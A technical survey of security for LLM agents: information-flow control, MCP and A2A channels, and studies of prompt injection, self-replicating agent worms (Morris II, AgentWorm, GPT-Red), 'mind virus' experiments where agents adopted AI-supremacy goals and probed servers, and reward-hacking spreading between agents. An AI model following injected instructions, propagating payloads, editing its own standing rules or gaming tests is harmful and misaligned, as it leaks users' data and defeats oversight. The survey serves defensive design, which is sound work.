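# Protocol design and information-flow control for communication between LLM agents

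## What agents exchange with users, tools and each other

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop, in which it can call tools and act on the results. The model only generates text, and the tools use that text to search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or book a train. Agents also hand work to other agents, which may belong to a different company. The model reads what the agent receives from tools and other agents, and any of it can cause harm if it contains an instruction that the user never gave or a secret that the agent then sends to the wrong person.

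Protocol design specifies the format of messages and the information that must accompany them. Information-flow control (IFC), a computer security technique from the 1970s, labels data, carries the labels to everything derived from it, and checks them before a program uses or releases the result. In agent systems, they are meant to keep a bad message in one part of the system from causing a bad action in another.

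*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rates agents above plain language models on six of seven measures, all except security. A model without tools can at worst output objectionable text, whereas an agent can corrupt a database or operate a machine wrongly.

### The agent loop

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is a useful example because one of its engineers has published an account of how it works. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) uses the term "harness" for the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles the text that goes to the model and carries out the tool calls in the model's output.

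A conversation starts with a system message containing the developer's standing instructions. The harness adds the name of each available tool, what it does, and what arguments it takes. Codex then inserts several items that the user didn't type in that session, including a note on which folders the agent may write to, the user's saved preferences, and the current working directory. The user's request comes last.

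The harness sends all this to the model as one prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for fragments of text, and the model produces new tokens in reply. Those tokens form either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If the user has asked for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the model's first output may well be a request to run a command that prints the file. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the application, not the model, is responsible for executing the call or declining to. Ordinary software can therefore check the call before it runs. Most of the defences that Costa and colleagues found relied instead on the model's training or on filters over its input and output.

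Once the command has run, the harness appends the tool call and its output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and when the user replies, the harness sends the entire history again, followed by the reply.

Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next one so that the servers can reuse earlier computation. This also affects security, because a paragraph from a web page that the agent fetched at the third step is still in the model's context at the fortieth, when the agent may be about to send an email. Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it only when the conversation is close to exceeding the model's context window (the most tokens it can handle at once).

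Costa and colleagues at Microsoft define the agent loop formally. A model is a function that takes a list of messages and a list of tools and returns either a tool call or a reply. A planner, the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next, receives the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. Their basic planner appends the latest message to the history. It then queries the model with the whole history, whether the message came from the user or from a tool. It makes any tool call the model requests, regardless of where the text in the history came from.

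### Instructions and data in one stream

Messages carry roles, which OpenAI's interface ranks, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Bolin describes a role as an indication of how much weight the content should have. Tool output enters Codex's list as a separate type of item, outside that ranking. But the harness or the server flattens the conversation, including the roles, into a single string before the model runs. The model's training determines how it weighs the parts, and no software prevents it from acting on a sentence in the wrong part.

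In a prompt injection attack, a third party writes text that an agent takes in as data but follows as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the system, because the recruiter will feed the CV in. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email in the mailbox contains an instruction to send the user's top email to an outside address. If an agent can also write to other agents, the injected text may include an instruction to pass it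 on to them.

Mixing commands with data is an old fault. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares it with the telephone network of the last century, which carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s, AT&T moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command.

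In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the boundary a database engine enforces between commands and stored values. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Developers can mark untrusted passages, train the model to prefer the developer's instructions, or run a detector over the input. David C grants that these measures make attacks harder, but says they all impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The conclusion is hedged, since it says that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated and concerns only current models. The hedge changes little for a designer, because a model that follows one injected instruction in a thousand is still a poor defense against an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

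David C prefers to classify the weakness as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an unprivileged party tricks into using its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models *inherently* confusable and recommends limiting the damage that confusion can cause.

### Three kinds of channel

A channel is any path that carries text or data to or from an agent. Kong and colleagues sort channels by who or what is at the other end, and use a trip to Beijing as an example.

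- **User-agent.** The user asks an agent to plan the trip, and at the end the agent returns the plan.
- **Agent-agent.** The agent splits the job into sightseeing, weather, tickets and hotel, finds a specialised agent for each part, hands the parts out and collects the results.
- **Agent-environment.** The agent looks up Beijing's weather online, and the sightseeing agent searches its own database or reads travel blogs. The environment here means tools, files, databases and web pages, anything that is neither a user nor an agent.

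This classification separates users, tools and other agents because each poses different risks. A user may type anything. A tool may return a web page whose author is unknown to everyone in the system. Even an honest agent may pass on text from such a page, so a blogger's sentence can reach the user's agent as if it were the other agent's own report.

Kong and colleagues count an exchange as agent communication only if it serves a task set by a user and at least one party is an agent. This definition suits a survey better than a security design because it leaves out a database that updates itself between tasks, or a tool that calls another tool, and both can put text where an agent will later read it. They also reason that an instruction from one agent to another always traces back to a user's request, which is true when the system works as intended but not under prompt injection.

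Two public standards now cover much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic proposed in November 2024, covers the agent-environment side. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026), its purpose is to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. A program called an MCP server provides access to, for example, a calendar or a weather service, and an agent can query any such server in the same format to find out what it offers. The project's announcement of its July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) names requests for listing tools, prompts (ready-made instructions) and resources (data to read). By then, monthly downloads of the development kits had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In Codex, a weather tool from an MCP server appears in the same list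 as the built-in command shell, but the sandbox that confines the shell does not extend to MCP tools. Bolin leaves the servers to enforce their own guardrails.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as a "common language" for agents built on different frameworks. Each agent publishes an agent card that lists its abilities and address. Another agent can look up the card and pass on a task without a person arranging the handover. The first stable version, which the Agentic AI Foundation dates to March 2026, added signed cards. A signature helps establish who issued a card, but not whether the text the agent later sends is safe to act on. That text enters the receiving model's prompt like any other text.

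### From access control to flow control

Operating systems usually protect a file by recording who may open it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) shows that this doesn't control where the contents go once somebody has opened the file. In its example, Tom lets Dick read a confidential file, but not Harry. Dick can copy the contents into a new file and, as its creator, let Harry read it without breaking any rule. Worse, this can happen even if Dick is loyal. If he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, the editor can be a Trojan horse that makes the copy and grants Harry access without Dick's knowledge.

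An agent that has read a hostile email is in much the same position as that editor. It does useful work with its user's permissions, but somebody else now influences part of what it does. Access control lets the agent read the mailbox and send mail, even when it uses the two together to leak a secret.

The first thorough attempts to close this gap came from military computing. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) adopted the government's scheme of classifications and "need to know" to guarantee that no program inside a computer could obtain information beyond its clearance. In Sandhu's summary, the model that grew out of their work has two central rules. A program may read only what is at or below its own level, and it may write only to what is at or above its own level. The second rule, which is the more unusual, applies only to programs, because any program may be a Trojan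 horse, whereas the scheme trusts people not to put secrets in an unclassified memo. If Tom and Dick hold Secret clearance and Harry holds none, the doctored editor can still make its copy, but the copy will be Secret and Harry's programs cannot open it. The two rules do not help if Harry is also cleared for Secret.

Three years later, Denning (1976) gave the idea its general form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Denning observed that access controls govern immediate access to an object but not the paths that information may take afterwards. In Denning's model, every piece of data has a security class, a relation states which classes may flow into which, and an operation gives the class of anything made from several sources. For instance, a record that combines medical and financial details may go only where both kinds may go. Under a few mild assumptions, the classes form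 a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single least class above both. If A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is secure, so a system can check one step at a time.

Denning also saw that information can move without being copied. If b starts at 1 and a program runs the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0", b then reveals whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow, in contrast to the explicit flow of an ordinary copy. Similarly, an agent that emails a supplier only when a confidential file contains a certain name leaks information about the file, even if the email quotes none of it. Covert channels are even less direct. A Secret program can signal to an unclassified one by, for example, using up memory in a pattern. The lattice models don't cover these channels,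 which Sandhu says could carry several million bits per second if engineers make no effort to counter them.

All this concerned secrecy, but Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, addressed whether information is valid. Its example is a database of interstate roads. Everyone may read the database, so its secrecy level is low, but the army's logistics depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. Because a single label cannot express both, Biba gave data a second label, the integrity level, based on how much damage sabotaging the data could do. Prompt injection is an integrity problem in this sense before it is a secrecy problem.

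One of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, fits agents closely. When a program reads something with a lower integrity level than its own, its level drops to match. A program may modify only things at or below its current level. Biba proved that if information can pass from one object to another through a chain of programs, however long, the last object's integrity level is no higher than the first's. This holds because each program in the chain reads before it writes, and can then write only at or below the level of what it read.

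According to the report, a program that reads low-integrity data can lose the right to modify objects it needs for its work, and the only remedy is to restart it. Agent designers have encountered the same problem, which they call label creep. For example, an agent that browses the web for its user reads untrusted data within seconds.

### Assuming that a component will fail

Safety engineering here means designing a system so that damage stays small when one of its parts fails, on the assumption that one eventually will. In agents, that part is usually the language model. David C accordingly advises relying on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and treating attempts to keep malicious text away from the model as a supplement. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's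 information should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no more power than a stranger has. This rule is essentially Biba's low-water mark, apparently reached independently.

A component other than the model must enforce such a rule. Biba's report takes from earlier military work the idea of a reference monitor, a component that must decide on every access, be impossible to tamper with, and be provably correct in applying the policy. A language model fails the last two requirements. A policy engine can aim to meet all three because it is ordinary software. It sits between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution, and it allows, blocks or refers the call according to labels and rules.

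In Costa and colleagues' office example, the hostile email arrives labelled as untrusted. While it is in the agent's context, the policy engine blocks consequential actions such as sending mail to an external address. The engine does not have to recognise the attack, so rewording the email does not help the attacker. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the user's messages, the system message, the tool descriptions and the model itself are sound, which is harder to justify when an agent connects to a stranger's MCP server. The label also does not distinguish malicious strangers from harmless ones, so the same rule blocks a reply to a customer's honest email.

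## How harmful instructions and behaviour spread between agents

An email containing injected instructions normally harms only the user whose agent reads it. The damage can grow if the agent's output carries the instructions to a second agent, which acts on them and sends them to a third. Since 2024, researchers have built such attacks in laboratories. More recently, they have found that agents also pick up rule-breaking from their teammates, even with no attacker or untrusted text. Labels on outside data would not prevent this.

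### Text that copies itself

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm for email assistants and named it Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm. The assistants used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software stores incoming mail and, for each reply, adds the most relevant stored messages to the model's prompt. The attacker sends an email whose text leads the model to repeat that text in its output. When the software retrieves the email, the assistant's reply contains both the attack and confidential details about the user, and the recipient's assistant stores that reply in turn. In an earlier version of the paper, the worm also sent spam, and the attacker put the instruction in images as well as text.

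Later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* extended the idea from email assistants to agents that work together in one system. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) groups both attacks with others that rely on a shared memory that stores incoming text word for word. Ordinary software copies the text, so these attacks don't depend on the model selecting it for storage.

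In June 2026 OpenAI found that its own models could copy prompt injections themselves. It was training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model it had built to attack other models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-Red the additional goal of writing injections that made the target repeat them on a channel that others could read. OpenAI published the results on 25 September under the title "Self-replicating prompt injections exist".

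In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole message, supposedly so that a scheduling system could index it. The agent did both, so its reply carried the instructions to the next reader. A filter that looks for threats or theft would miss these requests because neither looks malicious: people ask for replies in a particular language, and mail programs often quote earlier messages.

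*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes other examples that did more damage. In one, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, an agent removed a security scan from a build script. On the messaging service Slack, a trail of messages drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. The Slack case used GPT-5.5, while the email and file cases used research models based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

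OpenAI's examples all show a single agent reproducing the text, with no second agent receiving the copy and passing it on. Cross reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. But injection against individual agents has worked on commercial products. In September 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce, since fixed, that let an attacker use a poisoned sales form to take over agents and steal customer data without anyone clicking anything.

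### Instructions that survive a restart

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that Morris II stops spreading when the retrieval software no longer selects the poisoned email. Their own worm gets the agent to write the attack into a file that the agent loads every time it starts.

Their target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to chat services such as Telegram and Discord. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in plain text files, one for the agent's personality and another for its operating rules, including what to do when a session begins. The agent can edit these files, and the harness adds them to the system prompt at the start of every session without checking who last changed them.

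The attacker only needs to post in a channel that the agent reads. The post is written as routine setup advice to add some steps to the agent's operating rules. If the agent adds them, it will carry out the attacker's task at every start, and a further rule makes it repeat the advice whenever it posts in a shared channel. Biba's low-water mark policy would forbid that edit, because an agent that has just read a stranger's message could no longer modify its most trusted file. Under OpenClaw's default settings, the model decides whether to make the edit.

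Zhang and colleagues tried three routes into the agent: a web page under the attacker's control, a "skill" (an add-on package) from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message containing the instructions. They combined each route with three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further commands from the attacker's server. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the worm entered the file, ran after a restart, and then appeared in the agent's answer to a routine message in a new channel.

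The worm's success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. It succeeded in 82% of trials when spread through skills, compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. The gap was wider with GLM-5, where it succeeded in 90% of skill trials but only 39% of trials through each of the other two routes. Skills are probably more effective because installing one normally means following its setup instructions, so the worm's request looks legitimate.

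The worm could make up to three attempts on each target, which raised its success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. In 90 further trials with five restarts each, no agent removed the text once it was in the file.

In chains of up to five hops, the worm spread an average of 4.8 hops through skills and 4.1 through web pages, because each agent passed on a pointer to the same unchanged package or page. When the agents had to write out the instructions themselves, the average fell to 3.0. The wording grew vaguer with each copy, and a coordinator's directive became a colleague's suggestion.

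Zhang and colleagues first tried to defend against the worm by putting written warnings in the agent's own files, which they tested on four of the models. The worm succeeded 65% of the time without a warning and 55% of the time with general advice to be careful. The strictest wording they could find in public templates forbade the agent to change its own files at the request of messages, web pages or skills. With that wording, the worm still succeeded 37% of the time. In most of these failures, the model had read the warning and the worm's instructions in the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed whichever was more specific.

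They then tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls, which work outside the model:

| Control | Worm enters the file | Payload runs | Worm is passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox for all tools | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting shell commands stops the payload, but the agent edits files through a different tool, so it stays infected and keeps infecting others. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". The sandbox runs every tool, including the file editor, in a temporary container and discards the changes when the session ends. Its zeros result from this design and do not depend on the model's judgement. The sandbox would also discard edits that the owner wanted to keep, which may help explain why so few people use it. Zhang and colleagues found public configuration files from 50 real installations,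 and none had the sandbox switched on.

The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a framework whose code is separate from OpenClaw's and which scans skills for dangerous commands before installing them. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but adapted versions got past it and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. The laboratory conditions made it easier for the worm to spread, though. The researchers scripted the first infection, the channels carried little other traffic, and nobody was there to notice an assistant suddenly giving setup advice. The epidemic curves they project from these rates are therefore probably too steep.

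### Ideas that agents adopt and pass on

AgentWorm hides among routine maintenance, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL tested whether agents would openly argue one another into a new goal. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

The first experiment put six agents on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. Five were ordinary coding agents with tools for files, commands and private messages. The sixth could only send messages, and was instructed in its system prompt to win the others over to a cause. The four kinds of cause were the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote these prompts over about nine generations, using scores for how well each one had spread.

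At the end, the harness warned each coding agent that its context was about to disappear and let it write down what mattered to it. A model then scored these notes from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning clear advocacy of the cause, counted as infection. This is a strict test, since an agent that had only chatted about whales would not meet it.

The AI supremacy message infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign causes spread much more widely. The main exception was DeepSeek V3.2, which discussed AI welfare but failed to save it to memory. In several runs with Gemini 3 Flash, agents abandoned their coding tasks, wrote scripts to restore the message after a restart, and talked of "purging" teammates who had not joined. They rarely went further, though in one of 20 trials an agent ran commands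 that probed the cloud server hosting the experiment.

The network's layout clearly affected adoption. When the infected agent could message all the others, most conversions came directly from it. In a second layout, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest, and adoption was low because that agent seldom passed the message on. However, the prompts had evolved in the first layout, and an attacker who knew the real layout could optimise prompts for it.

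To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues connected agents in pairs, gave each agent ten turns, and then wiped their contexts. An infected agent could carry the idea to its next meeting only in its files. As in OpenClaw, the harness loaded one of these files into the system prompt at every start, and the agent could edit that file.

Ideas drifted when agents retold them. After some hops between agents, an argument for American dominance had become a note about dependence on Linux servers. Payloads with an instruction to copy them exactly avoided this drift, and some kept their ideology largely intact for ten hops. The researchers also evolved four payloads containing instructions to act: creating a file with an advert for a cryptocurrency, tampering with version-control commands, deleting a user's files, and running an install script from an unknown source. All four spread on both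 Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each presented its action as useful. For example, the file-deletion payload described the files as rubbish left behind by a previous user. A payload for stealing secrets had some success on Gemini but never spread on Haiku.

Where an agent stored the text strongly affected whether it spread. An agent with the text in the file that the harness loads at every start infected its next partner 55% of the time. An agent that had saved it elsewhere did so 17% of the time, mostly because it never brought the subject up again. AgentWorm exploited the same kind of file. The effect of storage location is probably the two studies' most useful finding for designers, because they decide whether an agent may edit its own standing instructions.

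Capability alone did not predict resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the action payloads even when they were in its own instructions, and it warned the other agent about them. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although it was immune to AI supremacy in the coding project. Agents with work to do spread payloads less, mainly because they focused on the work and didn't mention the payload. Telling agents they were on a social network also made them more suspicious of what they received.

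The strongest protection was a short paragraph in the agent's standing instructions, warning that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. With this warning, the action payloads stopped spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues then ran their evolutionary search against the warning for 15 generations, trying more than 150 payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one hop. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to delete the payload.

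This result seems at odds with the 37% success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured under their strictest warning. The two studies used different models and attacks, so they can't be compared directly, but the wording of the warnings may explain the difference. The mind-virus warning mentions explicit requests to pass the payload on, which every successful payload in that study contained. The warnings in the AgentWorm tests concerned untrusted content and changes to configuration files, and skills could evade them by looking like normal software. A warning therefore seems to work well when the agent can recognise the attack from its text. OpenAI's email example, which asks only for a full quotation, might not trigger the mind-virus warning.

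Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts from the period up to March 2026, removed a large spam campaign, and narrowed the rest to about 2,000 apparent attempts to spread a mind virus, by about 400 authors. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync produced nearly all the traffic, and the other agents stopped soon after they did. The researchers found no clear case of an idea passing from agent to agent. They conclude that the risk is real but limited for now, partly because an attacker who can reach every agent directly doesn't need agents to pass the idea on.

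### Cheating without an attacker

All these attacks begin with text that somebody designed to spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which spreads without any such text. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

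Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

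Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, where agents could read a shared record of each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would mark code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read the sentence, 4 cheated.

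When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example raised the rate from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid is cautious about this result because Hu and colleagues found in another setting that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

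Catching a cheat did not stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that read it went on to cheat. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. One is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing the label alone had a large effect. The other is that the code shows a method that works, which would explain why agents copied it even after a rejection.

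The effect carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% compared with 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

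Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. In a test with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

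Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with a broken test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates will not carry over directly to other work. But the problem for information-flow control is general. An integrity label would have marked the record as trusted, because it came from teammates inside the system and no outsider had touched it. The harm came from the label "accepted", which an automatic check applied based on a faulty test.

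### How well current models resist injection

The best measurements of resistance to injection come from automated attackers, because human testers are too slow. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker of the same name, trained at the same time as a group of defending models. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls part of the environment, such as a web page banner, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

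For an independent comparison, OpenAI recreated an arena that Dziemian and colleagues had built in 2025 to test indirect prompt injection, with scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Against GPT-5.1, human testers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

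OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the larger version, GPT-5.6 Sol, now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One class of attack discovered by GPT-Red's predecessor worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect injections, which are hidden in outside content, remain harder to resist. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the next model, which was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. The indirect figure matters more for agents because they spend their time reading web pages, files and other agents' messages.

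A score of 97.13% means that 2.87% of attacks succeed, or about one in 35. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Resending a failed message may achieve little, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts. The benchmark's attacks may also be easier or harder than those an agent faces in use.

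### The case for training, and against training alone

Training has advantages that outside controls lack. It protects the model on every channel, including ones the designer overlooked. It doesn't block a reply to an honest customer just because the email came from a stranger, and OpenAI found no loss of ability or increase in unjustified refusals in GPT-5.6. Training can also shape behaviour that labels can't. No label on the shared record would have made Claude Opus 5.5 report the broken tests. Developers can also add new attacks to the training as they find them. OpenAI has already made self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals, so future models will be trained against such injections before release.

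The same results provide the main argument against relying on training alone. OpenAI had trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against earlier versions of GPT-Red, yet the finished GPT-Red could still break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Resistance to an earlier version of the attacker was therefore poor evidence of resistance to the next one. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's figure of 0.05% in new settings, but the model had been trained against that attacker's methods, and a stronger attacker may do better.

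OpenAI does not treat training as sufficient either. In December 2025, it described its automated testing of a browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. The post calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie successfully, so the company limits what the worker can give away. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concludes that application code should check every tool call against what the user is allowed to do.

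A company can choose a resistant model for its own agents, but not for a supplier's or a stranger's. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the same worm succeeded 40% of the time on one model and 84% on another, and an infected agent that never ran the payload could still pass the worm on.

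## Mapping the channels and choosing which flows to forbid

Since some injections will succeed against any model, a designer has to decide in advance what a successful one can reach. The designer first lists everything each agent reads (its sources) and everything it can write to or act on (its sinks), noting who can put text into each source and who can read or be affected by what reaches each sink. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers a rule of thumb for judging the worst outcome: a model's mistake or an injection can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. The list therefore has to cover all the agent's permissions, including those it never normally uses.

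### An issue in a public repository

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue on a public repository to report a bug or request a feature. A pull request proposes a change to the files. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how a single issue could lead an agent to publish private data.

The researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one, which held a simple Pacman game. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server, and placed an injection in an issue on the public repository. When the account's owner asked about the open issues, Claude read the injection and copied data from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects,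 salary and plan to move to South America.

Every tool worked as its makers intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

The same flow appeared a year later in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows, which start an agent when something happens in a repository. In *GitLost*, Levi tested a workflow that read newly assigned issues, could post comments, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories. An issue written as a sales executive's request led the agent to post a private README as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but they failed when Levi varied the wording. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that nobody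 had to approve the agent's actions first.

Suppose a company runs a similar triage agent. It sorts and answers issues on a public repository, and searches a private one to see whether the team already knows about a bug. The company then adds a coding agent. When an issue describes a real bug, the triage agent sends a request to the coding agent, which changes the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. The company and its coding agent are fictional, but GitHub (2025) already lets an agent hand bug fixes to its Copilot coding agent through the MCP server.

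| Channel | Use | Who controls or can read it | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issues | Triage agent reads | Anyone with a GitHub account | A stranger's instructions steer the agent |
| Private repository | Both agents read | Company staff | Unreleased code enters a context that has a way out |
| Public comments | Triage agent writes | Anyone can read them | Private code becomes public |
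| Request for a fix | Triage agent writes, coding agent reads | Anyone whose text the triage agent has read | A stranger's instructions arrive as a colleague's task |
| Packages and online documentation | Coding agent reads | Outside publishers | Hostile code runs on the company's machine |
| Shell commands with network access | Coding agent runs | The owner of any server it contacts | Credentials leave the company |
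| Pull requests | Coding agent writes | Anyone can read them, and staff decide whether to merge | A back door reaches customers |
| Shared cache and logs | Both agents read and write | Every agent and job on the system | One bad run contaminates later ones |

The request for a fix is the easiest entry to get wrong. The third column has to list everyone who could have influenced the text, including a stranger, because the request's wording may come from an issue the stranger wrote. Someone doing the inventory hastily would list only the company, since the request passes between two of its own agents.

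GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* ranks content on GitHub itself more finely than "staff" and "anyone". Merged changes rank highest, followed by content from people with a formal role in the project and everything in private repositories, then content from other contributors, then content from strangers with no history, and finally content from blocked users. The ranking relies on the maintainers, so a hostile comment from a maintainer's hijacked account would still count as approved.

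### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. GitHub's MCP server supplied all three, which made the GitHub attack possible. More often, users create this combination themselves by connecting several tools, which MCP makes easy. A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, and any tool that can make a web request can send the data out.

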